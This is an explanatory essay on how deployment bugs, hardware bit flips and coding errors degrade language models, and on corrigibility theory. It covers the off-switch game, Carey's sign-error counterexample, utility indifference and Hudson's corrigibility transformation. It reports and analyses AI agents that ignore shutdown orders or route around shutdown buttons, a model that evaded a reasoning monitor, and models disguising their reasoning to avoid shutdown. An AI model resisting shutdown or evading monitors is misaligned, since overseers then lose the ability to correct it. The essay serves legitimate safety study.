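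log(p(a | c) / p(a)),

where p(a) is the probability of an answer given only the question, and p(a | c) its probability once the reasoning is known too. If reading the reasoning raises the probability of an answer from 0.1 to 0.8, that answer contributes log 8, or about 2.1. If the reasoning reveals nothing about the answer, it contributes zero.

Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models with deliberately degraded reasoning, including one that had learned to evade a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The method needs no monitor during training, so it doesn't directly teach the model to satisfy one. But reasoning can predict an answer well and still leave out the motive. A model that writes "I will make the function return 4" makes its output predictable without revealing that 4 is just the value the test checks for.

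The method also deliberately gives the reward code access to the reasoning again. An alteration test would then always show an effect, so testers would have to switch off the new part of the reward before checking the rest for accidental exposure.

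## What happens when a sound model is run wrongly?

A sound model gives bad answers when the software or chips running it malfunction. The fault doesn't change the model's stored weights, so tests before release may not reveal it. Once engineers fix the code or replace the chip, the model works as before, unlike a model that a training bug has changed.

In 2025, two companies described faults in how their models were run. At Anthropic, three bugs made some answers worse for weeks. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X within a day of a change to code outside the model.

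### From stored weights to an answer

A company that offers a language model to the public needs other programs besides the file of weights, and any of them can go wrong while the file stays intact.

| Step | What happens | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | A program sends the request to one of many servers | The request reaches a server with the wrong settings |
| Assembling the prompt | Code joins the company's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's message | Code adds instructions that the company has withdrawn |
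| Calculation | Chips combine the prompt with the weights and give every possible next token a probability | A defective circuit gets a multiplication wrong |
| Choosing a token | Code picks one of the more probable tokens at random | Code discards the most probable token |
| Repetition | The new token joins the text, and the last two steps start again | A wrong token near the start misdirects the rest |

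*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) divides the calculation into stages. The chips first process the whole prompt and store intermediate results, called the key-value cache, for reuse. They then produce the answer one token at a time. Huang and colleagues disturbed this process at different points in one arithmetic problem. Most disturbances made almost no difference, but at two points accuracy fell by up to 10 percent. The researchers suspect that at such points the model writes something the rest of the solution depends on, such as a number.

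According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company's code picks each token at random from the most probable ones, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999. Suppose a model has to continue "The capital of France is" and gives Paris a probability of 0.97, Lyon 0.02 and Nice 0.01. Correct code nearly always writes Paris. If a bug removes Paris before the choice, the code writes Lyon two times out of three, even though the weights and probabilities were right.

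### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In early August 2025, some users began to complain about the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic began investigating late that month and found three separate bugs.

Starting on 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8 percent of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts, of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which increased the share to 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests.

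About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even if each answer has only a 2 percent chance of being bad, someone who makes 18 independent requests has a 30 percent chance of getting at least one bad answer. But these requests weren't independent, because a server that had handled one request usually received the follow-ups as well. As a result, some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

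On 25 August, Anthropic installed a wrong configuration on its TPU servers. The servers sometimes assigned a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so answers to English questions might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The problem lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

The most obscure bug was in a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for TPUs. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that its code occasionally dropped the most probable token. The models calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. For example, suppose the highest probability is 0.501, which rounds to 0.5 in 16 bits. If one part of a program stores 0.5 and another part looks for a token with a probability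 of at least 0.501, no token qualifies.

Engineers added a workaround for the mismatch. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch itself, and took out the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been masking a different bug. To save time, the code used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for some models and batch sizes (numbers of requests processed together) this method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on.

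This bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic withdrew the change and switched to an exact method, accepting a small loss of efficiency. Anthropic does not report what share of requests was affected by this bug or by the wrong configuration.

### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to small groups first. It says these tests did not show the problems users were reporting because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, the evaluation results were noisy, and the bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

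Misrouting is hard to detect from an average score when it affects few requests. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of test questions correctly on a normal server and 60 percent on a wrong one, and 0.8 percent of requests go to a wrong one. The overall score falls by only 0.16 percentage points. A tester would need about 980,000 questions before the change and as many after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take about 80 questions on each, but only someone who already suspected the routing would think to do that.

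Anthropic has since developed tests that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also plans to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public, which matters because an evaluation on a correctly configured server can't reveal a routing error.

Safety evaluations have the same weakness. Suppose a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with "Sorry" 99 percent of the time. A bug that discards the most probable token could make the model comply instead, and a test on a server without the bug would not detect the problem. Anthropic reports no such case.

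### Grok and the withdrawn instructions

On 7 July 2025, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, xAI updated code that handles requests before they reach Grok's model. According to a company statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update unexpectedly brought back deprecated instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

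The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes the fault as an outdated instruction in the system prompt, the instructions a company places before a user's message. The outdated instruction led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, including extremist ones. Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* reports that xAI later deleted some of Grok's posts and changed its public system prompts.

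Outsiders could check only part of this account. They could read the new system prompt, which xAI published on GitHub, but it doesn't show what the upstream code added to requests on the night of 7 July. The posts stopped when xAI disabled Grok, but that doesn't help confirm the account, because disabling Grok would have stopped them whatever the cause.

xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, but Musk's own remarks don't fit that account very well. On 9 July, he complained that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to steer Grok away from both political extremes with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" at the foundation model level (post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*).

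These explanations could all be partly true. The old instructions may have told Grok to match the tone of a conversation, and the model may have been unusually likely to do so when the tone was extremist. Replaying the same posts with and without the instructions would show how much each contributed, but outsiders couldn't do this without the exact model and the upstream code. Anthropic's account is somewhat easier to check because it includes short programs that reproduce the compiler's behaviour, though outsiders can't verify the shares of requests it reports.

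If xAI had withdrawn the instructions, their return was a fault, and the requirement covers the posts that followed.

### Lost quality and active harm

Anthropic's bugs mostly made answers worse without directing them toward any goal. But the old instructions gave Grok a coherent task, and the model could still do it well. OpenAI's reversed GPT-2 was harmful for a similar reason.

However, severe faults can be easier to catch. Grok's posts were public and obviously offensive, and xAI stopped them after 16 hours. Anthropic's routing error was live for 30 days before engineers deployed a fix. A severe fault that people notice at once may therefore do less harm than a milder one that lasts.

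The worst combination is serious harm that nobody notices for months, as with the open network in Anthropic's hacking tests.

### Bit flips and defective chips

Even if all the code is correct, the hardware may not execute it correctly. Radiation or a fluctuation in voltage can flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, without damaging the chip. Such an error may disappear when the program runs again, so repeating a calculation can reveal it.

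A defective chip can make the same mistake repeatedly. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) lists three causes: manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, weak parts that fail early in use, and wear. Some defects hold a bit permanently at 0 or 1. Others slow a signal slightly, so that errors appear only at certain voltages or clock speeds. When a fault produces a wrong result without a crash or warning, engineers call it silent data corruption.

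Error-correcting memory typically repairs one wrong bit in a stored item and detects two. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that such memory does not protect against mistakes during calculation.

The effect of a flip depends heavily on which bit it hits. Many models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which resembles scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent E, which sets the size of the number, and seven give a fraction m, which sets its digits:

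x = ±2^(E − 127) × (1 + m/128).

For the number 0.75, E is 126 and m is 64. The table shows what happens to it when one bit flips.

| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Last bit of the fraction | 0.754 |
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit (0 becomes 1) | 1.5 |
| Fourth-lowest exponent bit (1 becomes 0) | 0.0029 |
| Highest exponent bit (0 becomes 1) | about 2.6 × 10³⁸ |

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for flips in the exponent bits, numbered 0 to 7 from the lowest. A flip in bit j multiplies the value by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0, and divides it by the same amount if the bit was 1. Most weights in a language model are smaller than 2, and every such number has a 0 in its highest exponent bit, so flipping that bit nearly always makes a weight far too large.

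Huang and colleagues tested bit flips in float16, a format with five exponent bits. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes a number by a factor of 65,536, and doing so cut one model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions to 63 percent. Flipping any other bit left accuracy at 80 percent or higher. They also found bfloat16 more fragile than float16 because its exponent is longer.

Real chips may produce fewer extreme errors than random bit flips would. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that only about 1 percent of the wrong values produced by simulated faults in a GPU's circuits were infinite or undefined. One reason is that the circuits for exponents are simpler and more reliable than those for fractions. An alarm triggered only by infinite or undefined values would miss most of the corruption.

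### How often it happens

Silent data corruption is rare on any one chip but routine in a large training run. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from Meta and Google. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, whose largest version used 16,000 GPUs. Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini.

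Meta's figure works out to one interruption per GPU about every 390 years. At that rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every day and a half. The true rate of corruption may be higher, since Meta could count only the cases it noticed.

Ordinary processors have the same problem. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites tests by Dixit and colleagues, who found hundreds of defective processors among hundreds of thousands of machines, or roughly one in a thousand.

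### What it does to training

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests for silent corruption. They trained identical models on these machines and on healthy ones, and arranged the software so that any difference had to come from the hardware. In a single training step, the errors changed the gradient by at most 5.1 percent. The loss looked the same as on a healthy machine throughout pretraining, but the weights drifted steadily away from the correct ones.

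A faulty machine can change a model's weights without making the model less accurate. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B to answer multiple-choice questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as those from healthy machines. Their answers differed no more than if someone had shuffled the training examples. But on one set of questions, a model trained on a faulty machine scored zero, compared with 91 percent for one trained on a healthy machine, because its loss had jumped shortly before training ended. On other machines, the jump came earlier and training recovered.

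Other researchers inject errors on purpose to find out which matter most. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the matrix multiplications of small Llama models, and only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. Faults did far more damage in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, than in the forward pass, which calculates the model's output. In one sensitive part of the calculation, faults in one step out of a thousand left the final loss at its normal value of 4.30, while faults in one step out of ten raised it to 4.77 and faults in every step raised it to 7.38. Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately set these rates much higher than those in real training.

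Altenbernd and colleagues also found that a common safeguard can backfire. Developers usually limit the length of the gradient g to a maximum τ by multiplying any longer gradient by τ/‖g‖. If one corrupted value makes the length infinite, the multiplier is zero and the whole gradient becomes zero too. The researchers used a single GPU, but warn that in distributed training one faulty chip could cancel the work of thousands of others for that step.

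In two small models, Xia and colleagues found that the faults with the largest effect on the loss at the end of training hardly changed it at first. These faults corrupted the queries and keys, the values that determine how much each earlier token influences the next. Faults in most other parts of the forward pass caused bigger initial jumps in the loss, which later training steps largely repaired. However, Xia and colleagues compared the final effects with the differences between fault-free runs, which were below 0.0005, so an effect can count as lasting and still be tiny.

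Permanent defects give training less chance to recover because they keep causing errors. Tyagi and colleagues simulated such defects in 7,664 training runs and concluded that models withstand infrequent faults, but that even moderate fault rates in certain circuits and number formats can make training fail.

### What it does to a model in use

A single random bit flip usually does little to a finished model. Huang and colleagues injected flips one at a time into three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on 13 tasks. In the worst cases, the three models' average accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5 on mathematics or programming. Later layers often dampen an error from an earlier one, so flips in the last three or four layers did more damage. For long answers, a flip in a stored weight was worse than a flip in one calculation,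 because it affected every token that followed.

Such averages can hide rare but severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials of a small language model with random bit flips at a very high rate. Most trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 its ability to predict text collapsed.

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped between one in a trillion and one in ten thousand of the bits in a model's weights and examined the resulting wrong answers. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, that means anywhere from usually no flips to nearly 13 million. At low rates, the models still wrote fluently but made errors of logic. At higher rates, their answers to maths problems mixed languages or broke off early, and eventually became meaningless strings. In programming tasks, the answers went straight from faulty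 logic to gibberish once the rate passed one in a billion. Wen and colleagues put typical rates for on-chip memory between one in ten billion and one in a hundred million, so even ordinary hardware may cause the milder failures.

The mildest damage is the hardest to recognise, since a fluent answer with one faulty step looks like an ordinary mistake by the model. Symptoms also don't reliably reveal their cause. Chinese characters in an English answer could come from flipped bits or, as happened at Anthropic, from a wrong configuration.

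### Could a hardware fault make a model harmful?

In these hardware experiments, researchers recorded the loss, the accuracy of answers, the quality of text prediction and the form mistakes took. None of the experiments measured harmful behaviour. A wrong answer can do harm, for example if it gives someone the wrong dose of a medicine, but the experiments don't show whether a damaged model is more likely to deceive its users or to help with a dangerous request.

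Random bit flips probably rarely give a model a harmful aim. Pursuing such an aim takes coherent action over many steps, and random damage tends to make a model less coherent. Attackers who choose which bits to flip may be able to avoid this loss of coherence.

This argument is weaker for refusals. A model that already knows how to do something dangerous only has to fail to refuse, so damage too slight to affect its accuracy might be enough to make it comply.

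Researchers could test this without much new work by running the fault-injection tool that Huang and colleagues published while asking a model for things it should refuse. If 3,000 random bit flips produced no extra compliance, researchers could be 95 percent confident that the chance of a flip causing it is below 0.1 percent. That would be reassuring about isolated flips, but less so about a defective chip that repeats the same error in every answer.

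## Does an agent that is unsure of its goal tolerate errors in its own code?

An agent that is unsure of its goal tolerates some errors in its code, but not errors in the part that describes what it is unsure about. Engineers usually have to stop a faulty system before they can repair it, so they need an agent that lets them stop it. Uncertainty gives the agent a reason to allow this, because an order to stop is evidence of what people want. But programmers have to specify which wishes the agent considers possible, and a mistake there can remove that reason.

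### Why an uncertain agent would obey

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences. The human knows these preferences, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possibility, called its prior, and learns more from what the human does. They prove that the robot can play as well as possible using only the current situation and its current beliefs about the preferences.

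In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the same researchers give the human an off switch and let the robot bypass it. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off.

| Robot's choice | Value if the human would allow the action | Value if the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
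| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. It thinks there is an 80 percent chance that they are rubbish, in which case clearing them is worth 10, and a 20 percent chance that they matter, in which case the loss is 20. Acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action only when the papers are rubbish, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone and waiting instead of acting without asking.

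With a rational human, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0]·Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·Pr(U < 0)},

which here is the smaller of 8 and 4. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

The robot has less incentive to wait for the human if the human makes mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, waiting is worth 6.8, which is still more than the 4 from acting without waiting. But if the robot is 99 percent sure that the papers are rubbish, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting only 8.9, so it bypasses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch. They also warn against making a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is too unsure of what people want is of little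 use to them.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) reach a similar conclusion about orders in general in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. If the human is not perfectly rational, a robot that works out the human's preferences and acts on them can do better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. Since such a robot refuses some orders even when it works as designed, an operator whose order it refuses may not be able to tell whether it is faulty.

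### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof assumes that U really is drawn from the probability distribution the robot starts with. Milli and colleagues' result also requires the robot to draw the right conclusions from the orders it receives.

A bug can make this assumption false. Suppose the robot's code stores the loss of 20 as a gain of 20. The robot now expects clearing the papers to be worth either 10 or 20, with an average of 12. It is still uncertain about U, but only about how good the action is. Since the human has no good reason to object in either case, the robot would treat an objection as a mistake. If it expects the human to be wrong 10 percent of the time, waiting is worth only 10.8, so it throws the papers out without asking.

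Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves the result again in a setting where the human sends the robot a signal about their preferences. It also assumes that both players know the correct prior, though it acknowledges this is unlikely in practice.

The result also depends on the robot having no source of information other than the human. A robot that could learn the same thing elsewhere might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both how information reaches the agent and how accurate its beliefs are.

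### Carey's counterexample

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm a single sign error can do. In its example, an agent chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ represents the human's preferences and is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and tells the agent which action to take.

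In 10 percent of cases, the agent's code contains a sign error, and the agent maximises 2 + 52θ instead. It knows the right probabilities for θ but doesn't know that its reward function may be wrong. It expects the risky action to be worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says.

Carey then adds a shutdown button, which the human can press after the agent has chosen the risky action but before the damage is done. Shutting down is worth 0, but the faulty agent still expects at least 2 from continuing, so it ignores the order. It assumes that the human gives the wrong order less than 1 percent of the time, but no value of θ would make this order right, so it can only explain the order as a human mistake.

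The table shows the best the human can achieve.

| Agent's code | θ | Chance | What the agent does | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | Takes the risky action, as ordered | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | Takes the safe action, as ordered | 1 |
| Sign error | 0 | 5% | Takes the risky action, as ordered | 2 |
| Sign error | 1 | 5% | Takes the risky action and ignores the shutdown order | −50 |

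The last row lowers the average payoff by 2.5, bringing the total to −1.05. Even if the human got the maximum of 2 in all the other cases, those cases would contribute only 1.9. Every strategy therefore loses on average, and the human would do better never to switch the agent on.

The 10 percent figure is invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it very much. The game is worth 1.5 with correct code, and its expected value turns negative once the chance of the sign error exceeds about 6 percent. If the possible loss were 5,000 instead of 50, that threshold would be about 0.06 percent.

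In Carey's example, the bug that makes the agent dangerous also makes it ignore the shutdown button, so the button fails when people need it. He adds that a wrong prior would cause the same problem, and that a wrong discount rate (how much the agent values later rewards) would cause related ones. A defender of CIRL could fairly reply that any method fails if programmers implement it wrongly, and that a simple test would find a reversed sign. But Carey argues that a shutdown button is there for the occasions when every other precaution has failed.

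### Hard-coding the shutdown order

A programmer could make the agent always shut down when told to, whatever it expects to gain by continuing. The human can then order the safe action and press the button if the agent disobeys. This strategy earns 1 when the code is correct and 0 when it isn't, or 0.9 on average. A human who orders the risky action when θ is 0, and presses the button only if the agent disobeys, earns 1.45, almost as much as with code that never fails.

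Only the code that recognises the order and stops the agent has to be correct, as long as the agent can't get around that code. Carey next gives the agent a route to the risky action's reward that avoids the point where the button works, and the faulty agent takes it. The agent expects the human to let it continue, but it also allows for a mistaken shutdown. If it expects a reward of 28 on average and puts the chance of a mistaken shutdown at one in 1,000, avoiding the button raises its expected reward by 0.028. That is enough to make it take the detour when the detour doesn't reduce its reward, and the human again loses 2.5 on average.

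### Rewarding the agent for shutting down

A shutdown bonus large enough to outweigh the 54 that a faulty agent may expect also outweighs the 2 that a correct agent can expect at best. If the designers add such a bonus, both agents shut down instead of doing anything useful, and the game is worth nothing.

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, sets the bonus for shutting down equal to the reward the agent would have expected from carrying on. A faulty agent that expects 28 from carrying on also gets 28 for shutting down, so in principle it has no reason to resist. The method doesn't need a correct reward function, because the bonus matches the agent's expectation even when that expectation is wrong.

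Carey first considers a simple version, which calculates the payment once the agent has reached the button. If avoiding the button is even slightly worse for the agent than going past it, the agent goes past it, and the human can earn 0.9 again. But if the agent gains even slightly by avoiding it, for example by using the button's parts or computing power for something else, the agent avoids it and the human loses. The outcome depends on a tiny difference that the designers may not be able to predict. An agent could also have a reason to build a helper without a shutdown button.

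In another version, the compensating reward equals the reward the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown. The agent is then indifferent between shutting down and avoiding shutdown, which leaves its choice undefined. Carey considers breaking ties in the human's favour, but the agent would then defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of a shutdown, and there would be little point in letting it make decisions.

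*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) suggests that the problem lies in using a single reward. It proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet all the standard criteria for corrigibility throughout a class of environments where the agent can be shut down and can tamper with its rewards. It proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that the safety rewards rule out certain actions before the agent considers its task. A sign error in the task reward then could not override the shutdown order. But a sign error in the top safety reward would be worse than before, because no other reward ranks above it.

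### Letting the agent consider more possible goals

A broader prior would have solved Carey's original problem. Milli and colleagues show that a robot of this kind never follows an order that would be wrong under every preference it considers possible. In Carey's example, the sign error makes the order to take the safe action appear wrong in this way. If the programmers had also allowed θ to be −1, the faulty formula, 2 + 52θ, would have given −50 for that value, and the agent could have made sense of the order.

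Suppose the agent gives θ = −1 a prior probability of 1 percent, and expects a mistaken shutdown order once in 1,000 cases. After a shutdown order, the probability it gives to θ = −1 rises to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91.

It now expects to lose about 43 by continuing, so it stops. A prior probability of 0.1 percent would have been enough. The extra possibility doesn't make an agent with correct code behave worse in this game.

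Experiments by Milli and colleagues support the same conclusion. In their simulations, a robot chose among ten actions, and the human's preferences depended on ten features of each action. Robots whose models left out some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than robots that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

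The usual objection is that an agent stops deferring once it has learned enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot's incentive to wait falls to zero as its uncertainty disappears. This does no harm if the robot's conclusions are right. But suppose Carey's faulty agent concludes from experience that the probability of θ = −1 is one in a million. A shutdown order raises this to only 0.1 percent, so the agent carries on. A bug in the learning code could make the agent this confident too early, for example by counting each piece of evidence ten times.

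Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is wrong. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and records how often it would have chosen the same action using its own model. If the orders and its own choices often differ, it keeps obeying permanently. In simulations with missing features, this robot did better than one without the check. The check would also catch Carey's sign error if the agent had a chance to practise, because an agent using the faulty model would never choose the safe action.

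Carey replies with a different bug. Suppose the code gives "shut down" and "carry on" the same label, and runs "carry on" whenever the agent chooses that label. During the trial period the human orders a shutdown each time, the agent finds that its model predicted every order correctly, and the check passes. From then on the agent ignores every order to shut down.

A broad prior lets an agent tolerate those mistakes in its reward function that the prior happens to cover, but the code that updates the agent's beliefs, interprets human behaviour and distinguishes between actions still has to be correct. Carey doubts that an agent could be uncertain about everything that matters, because reasoning about all possible worlds and values takes far too much computation. Programmers would have to use approximations, which could contain their own bugs.

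### Agents that help to repair themselves

Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) offers a more optimistic view of small errors. Christiano uses the word for an agent that helps people find out whether they built it correctly, fix their mistakes and stay in control. Soares and colleagues introduced the term in a 2015 paper with the same title. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), their criteria include a tendency to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break.

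Christiano describes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. It turns off when told to because the overseer wants it to, and Christiano thinks even a rough model of what people want makes this easy to predict. An agent with only an approximate idea of the overseer's preferences also knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve, so it would help to correct itself and design successors that are easier to correct. He compares such agents to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep doesn't matter, instead of along a balance beam. He expects CIRL to be more fragile, because an agent with even a slightly wrong model of people's values could end up working against them.

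This would help with Carey's sign error if the error affected only the agent's estimate of the risky action's value. The agent could overestimate that value and still predict correctly that the overseer wants it to stop. But if the error is in the code that ranks actions by the overseer's expected approval, the agent chooses whatever the overseer would like least, including resisting shutdown. A sign error in training could have the same effect. One such error trained GPT-2 to write the kind of text its raters had scored lowest, and an agent that learns deference from reversed rewards would learn to resist its overseer.

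Christiano concedes much of this, including that some small changes to an agent could take it out of the ravine and that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against robustness failures. His argument is also informal. It gives good reason to expect an agent to help correct mistakes about people's preferences, but much weaker reason to expect it to help fix bugs in the code that makes it want to help.

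### Making obedience the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would give an agent no goal except corrigibility. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, he argues that any other goal, even a good one, gives an agent reasons to resist correction. Training would reward the agent for traits such as being willing to shut down or give up power.

In Carey's game, the faulty agent disobeys because it expects a large reward from its task. An agent without a task reward doesn't have that motive, and its programmers have one less formula to write correctly. But its safety then depends entirely on the code that rewards corrigibility. If that code has a sign error, the agent's only goal is to resist correction. Harms himself calls the plan "extremely dangerous" and would prefer to slow AI development down. He says almost nobody has tested it, so there is no evidence about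 how such an agent copes with faults.

In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith compares the room for error in an AI that people could trust to run the future without correction and in one that follows instructions safely. The first needs almost perfect values, because optimising hard for slightly wrong ones could destroy nearly everything people care about. The second mainly needs to reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith thinks it could do this even if its motives were strange in other ways.

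Carlsmith is writing about what training produces, but his argument also applies to some bugs. An agent that refuses to bypass a shutdown button will refuse whether it expects to gain 2 or 54, so a mistake in its estimate of the gain does less harm. Training still has to produce that refusal, and a bug could weaken it without anyone noticing. A bug in the software that runs the model could also present it with situations that nobody tested. Carlsmith acknowledges that an agent might find another harmful strategy that its scruples don't rule out, or fake good behaviour during training. He thinks the approach might work, but that relying on it with AI systems more intelligent than people is extremely dangerous.

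### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way of changing almost any goal so that the agent accepts correction. Corrections, which Hudson calls updates, include shutdown orders and changes to the agent's goal. The method has three parts:

- The agent gets a way to refuse any update at no cost, so it has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates by other means.
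- The agent receives a reward for each action as if it had refused updates, even if it accepts them, plus a small bonus δ for accepting.
- The agent receives the whole reward when it chooses the action, and cares only about that immediate reward, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

If Q(a, refuse) is the value of action a under the original goal when the agent refuses updates, the new reward for accepting them is

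R(a, accept) = Q(a, refuse) + δ,

and the reward for refusing is Q(a, refuse) alone.

In one of Hudson's examples, an agent must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown order, and can first detour to a button that prevents such orders. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 1, the tile triggers an order half the time, and δ is 0.1.

| Action | Original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
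| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Make the detour, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Make the detour, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes directly and refuses to shut down. If the designers only forbid refusal, it takes the detour. With the new reward, it goes directly and shuts down if told to. Hudson proves that the method works for every goal that doesn't include its own preservation, with no loss of performance before an update arrives.

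This design comes closest to tolerating Carey's bug. An agent with the wrong sign in its original reward function still prefers the risky action, but it gets slightly more reward if it also accepts shutdown. Hudson notes that the incentive to accept updates doesn't depend on the accuracy of Q, as long as the code uses the same estimate for accepting and refusing.

Other sign errors would defeat it. If the bonus has the wrong sign, the agent refuses updates. If a bug reverses the whole reward, the agent refuses updates and also chooses the actions with the lowest value under the original goal. The code that delivers updates also has to work, because the agent can't accept an update it never receives.

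The method also shares a weakness with utility indifference. Hudson states in a footnote that disrupting updates must leave the agent at least slightly worse off. If the agent could instead gain 0.01 by dismantling the shutdown system and using the parts, doing so would be worth 10.01 under the original goal, compared with 10 for going directly. The new reward keeps that order, so the agent would dismantle the system even though it isn't trying to avoid being shut down.

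Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In one, agents with the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the other, agents had to accept a change of goal, and the method again came closest to the intended behaviour, although a large reward for accepting updates also worked well. When Hudson described the new goal to language models in a prompt, they much less often disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down. These tests support the claim about incentives, but they were not designed to test what happens when a programmer implements the method incorrectly.

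All of these designs depend on some code being right when the rest is wrong. Carey wants that code to be a small shutdown module that programmers could verify, attached to an agent with no incentive to remove it.

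## Can verification remove the bugs?

Verification can remove most bugs from the code a proof covers, but not from anything the proof assumes. In formal verification, engineers write an exact specification of a program, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program meets it for every possible input. Carey's shutdown module would suit this method because it is small. The software that trains and runs a modern model is much larger, and the model's behaviour also depends on weights that nobody wrote.

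### How a proof exposes a bug

*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) gives a small example. A programmer needs the gradient of log(1 + eˣ), which is eˣ/(1 + eˣ), but writes 1/(1 + eˣ). Both expressions equal 0.5 at x = 0, so a test with that input passes. At x = 2, the program returns 0.12 instead of 0.88.

The programmer then tries to prove the program correct for every x, using Lean, a programming language in which people can also state theorems and check proofs. Lean applies the rules of calculus and reduces the theorem to

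1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ).

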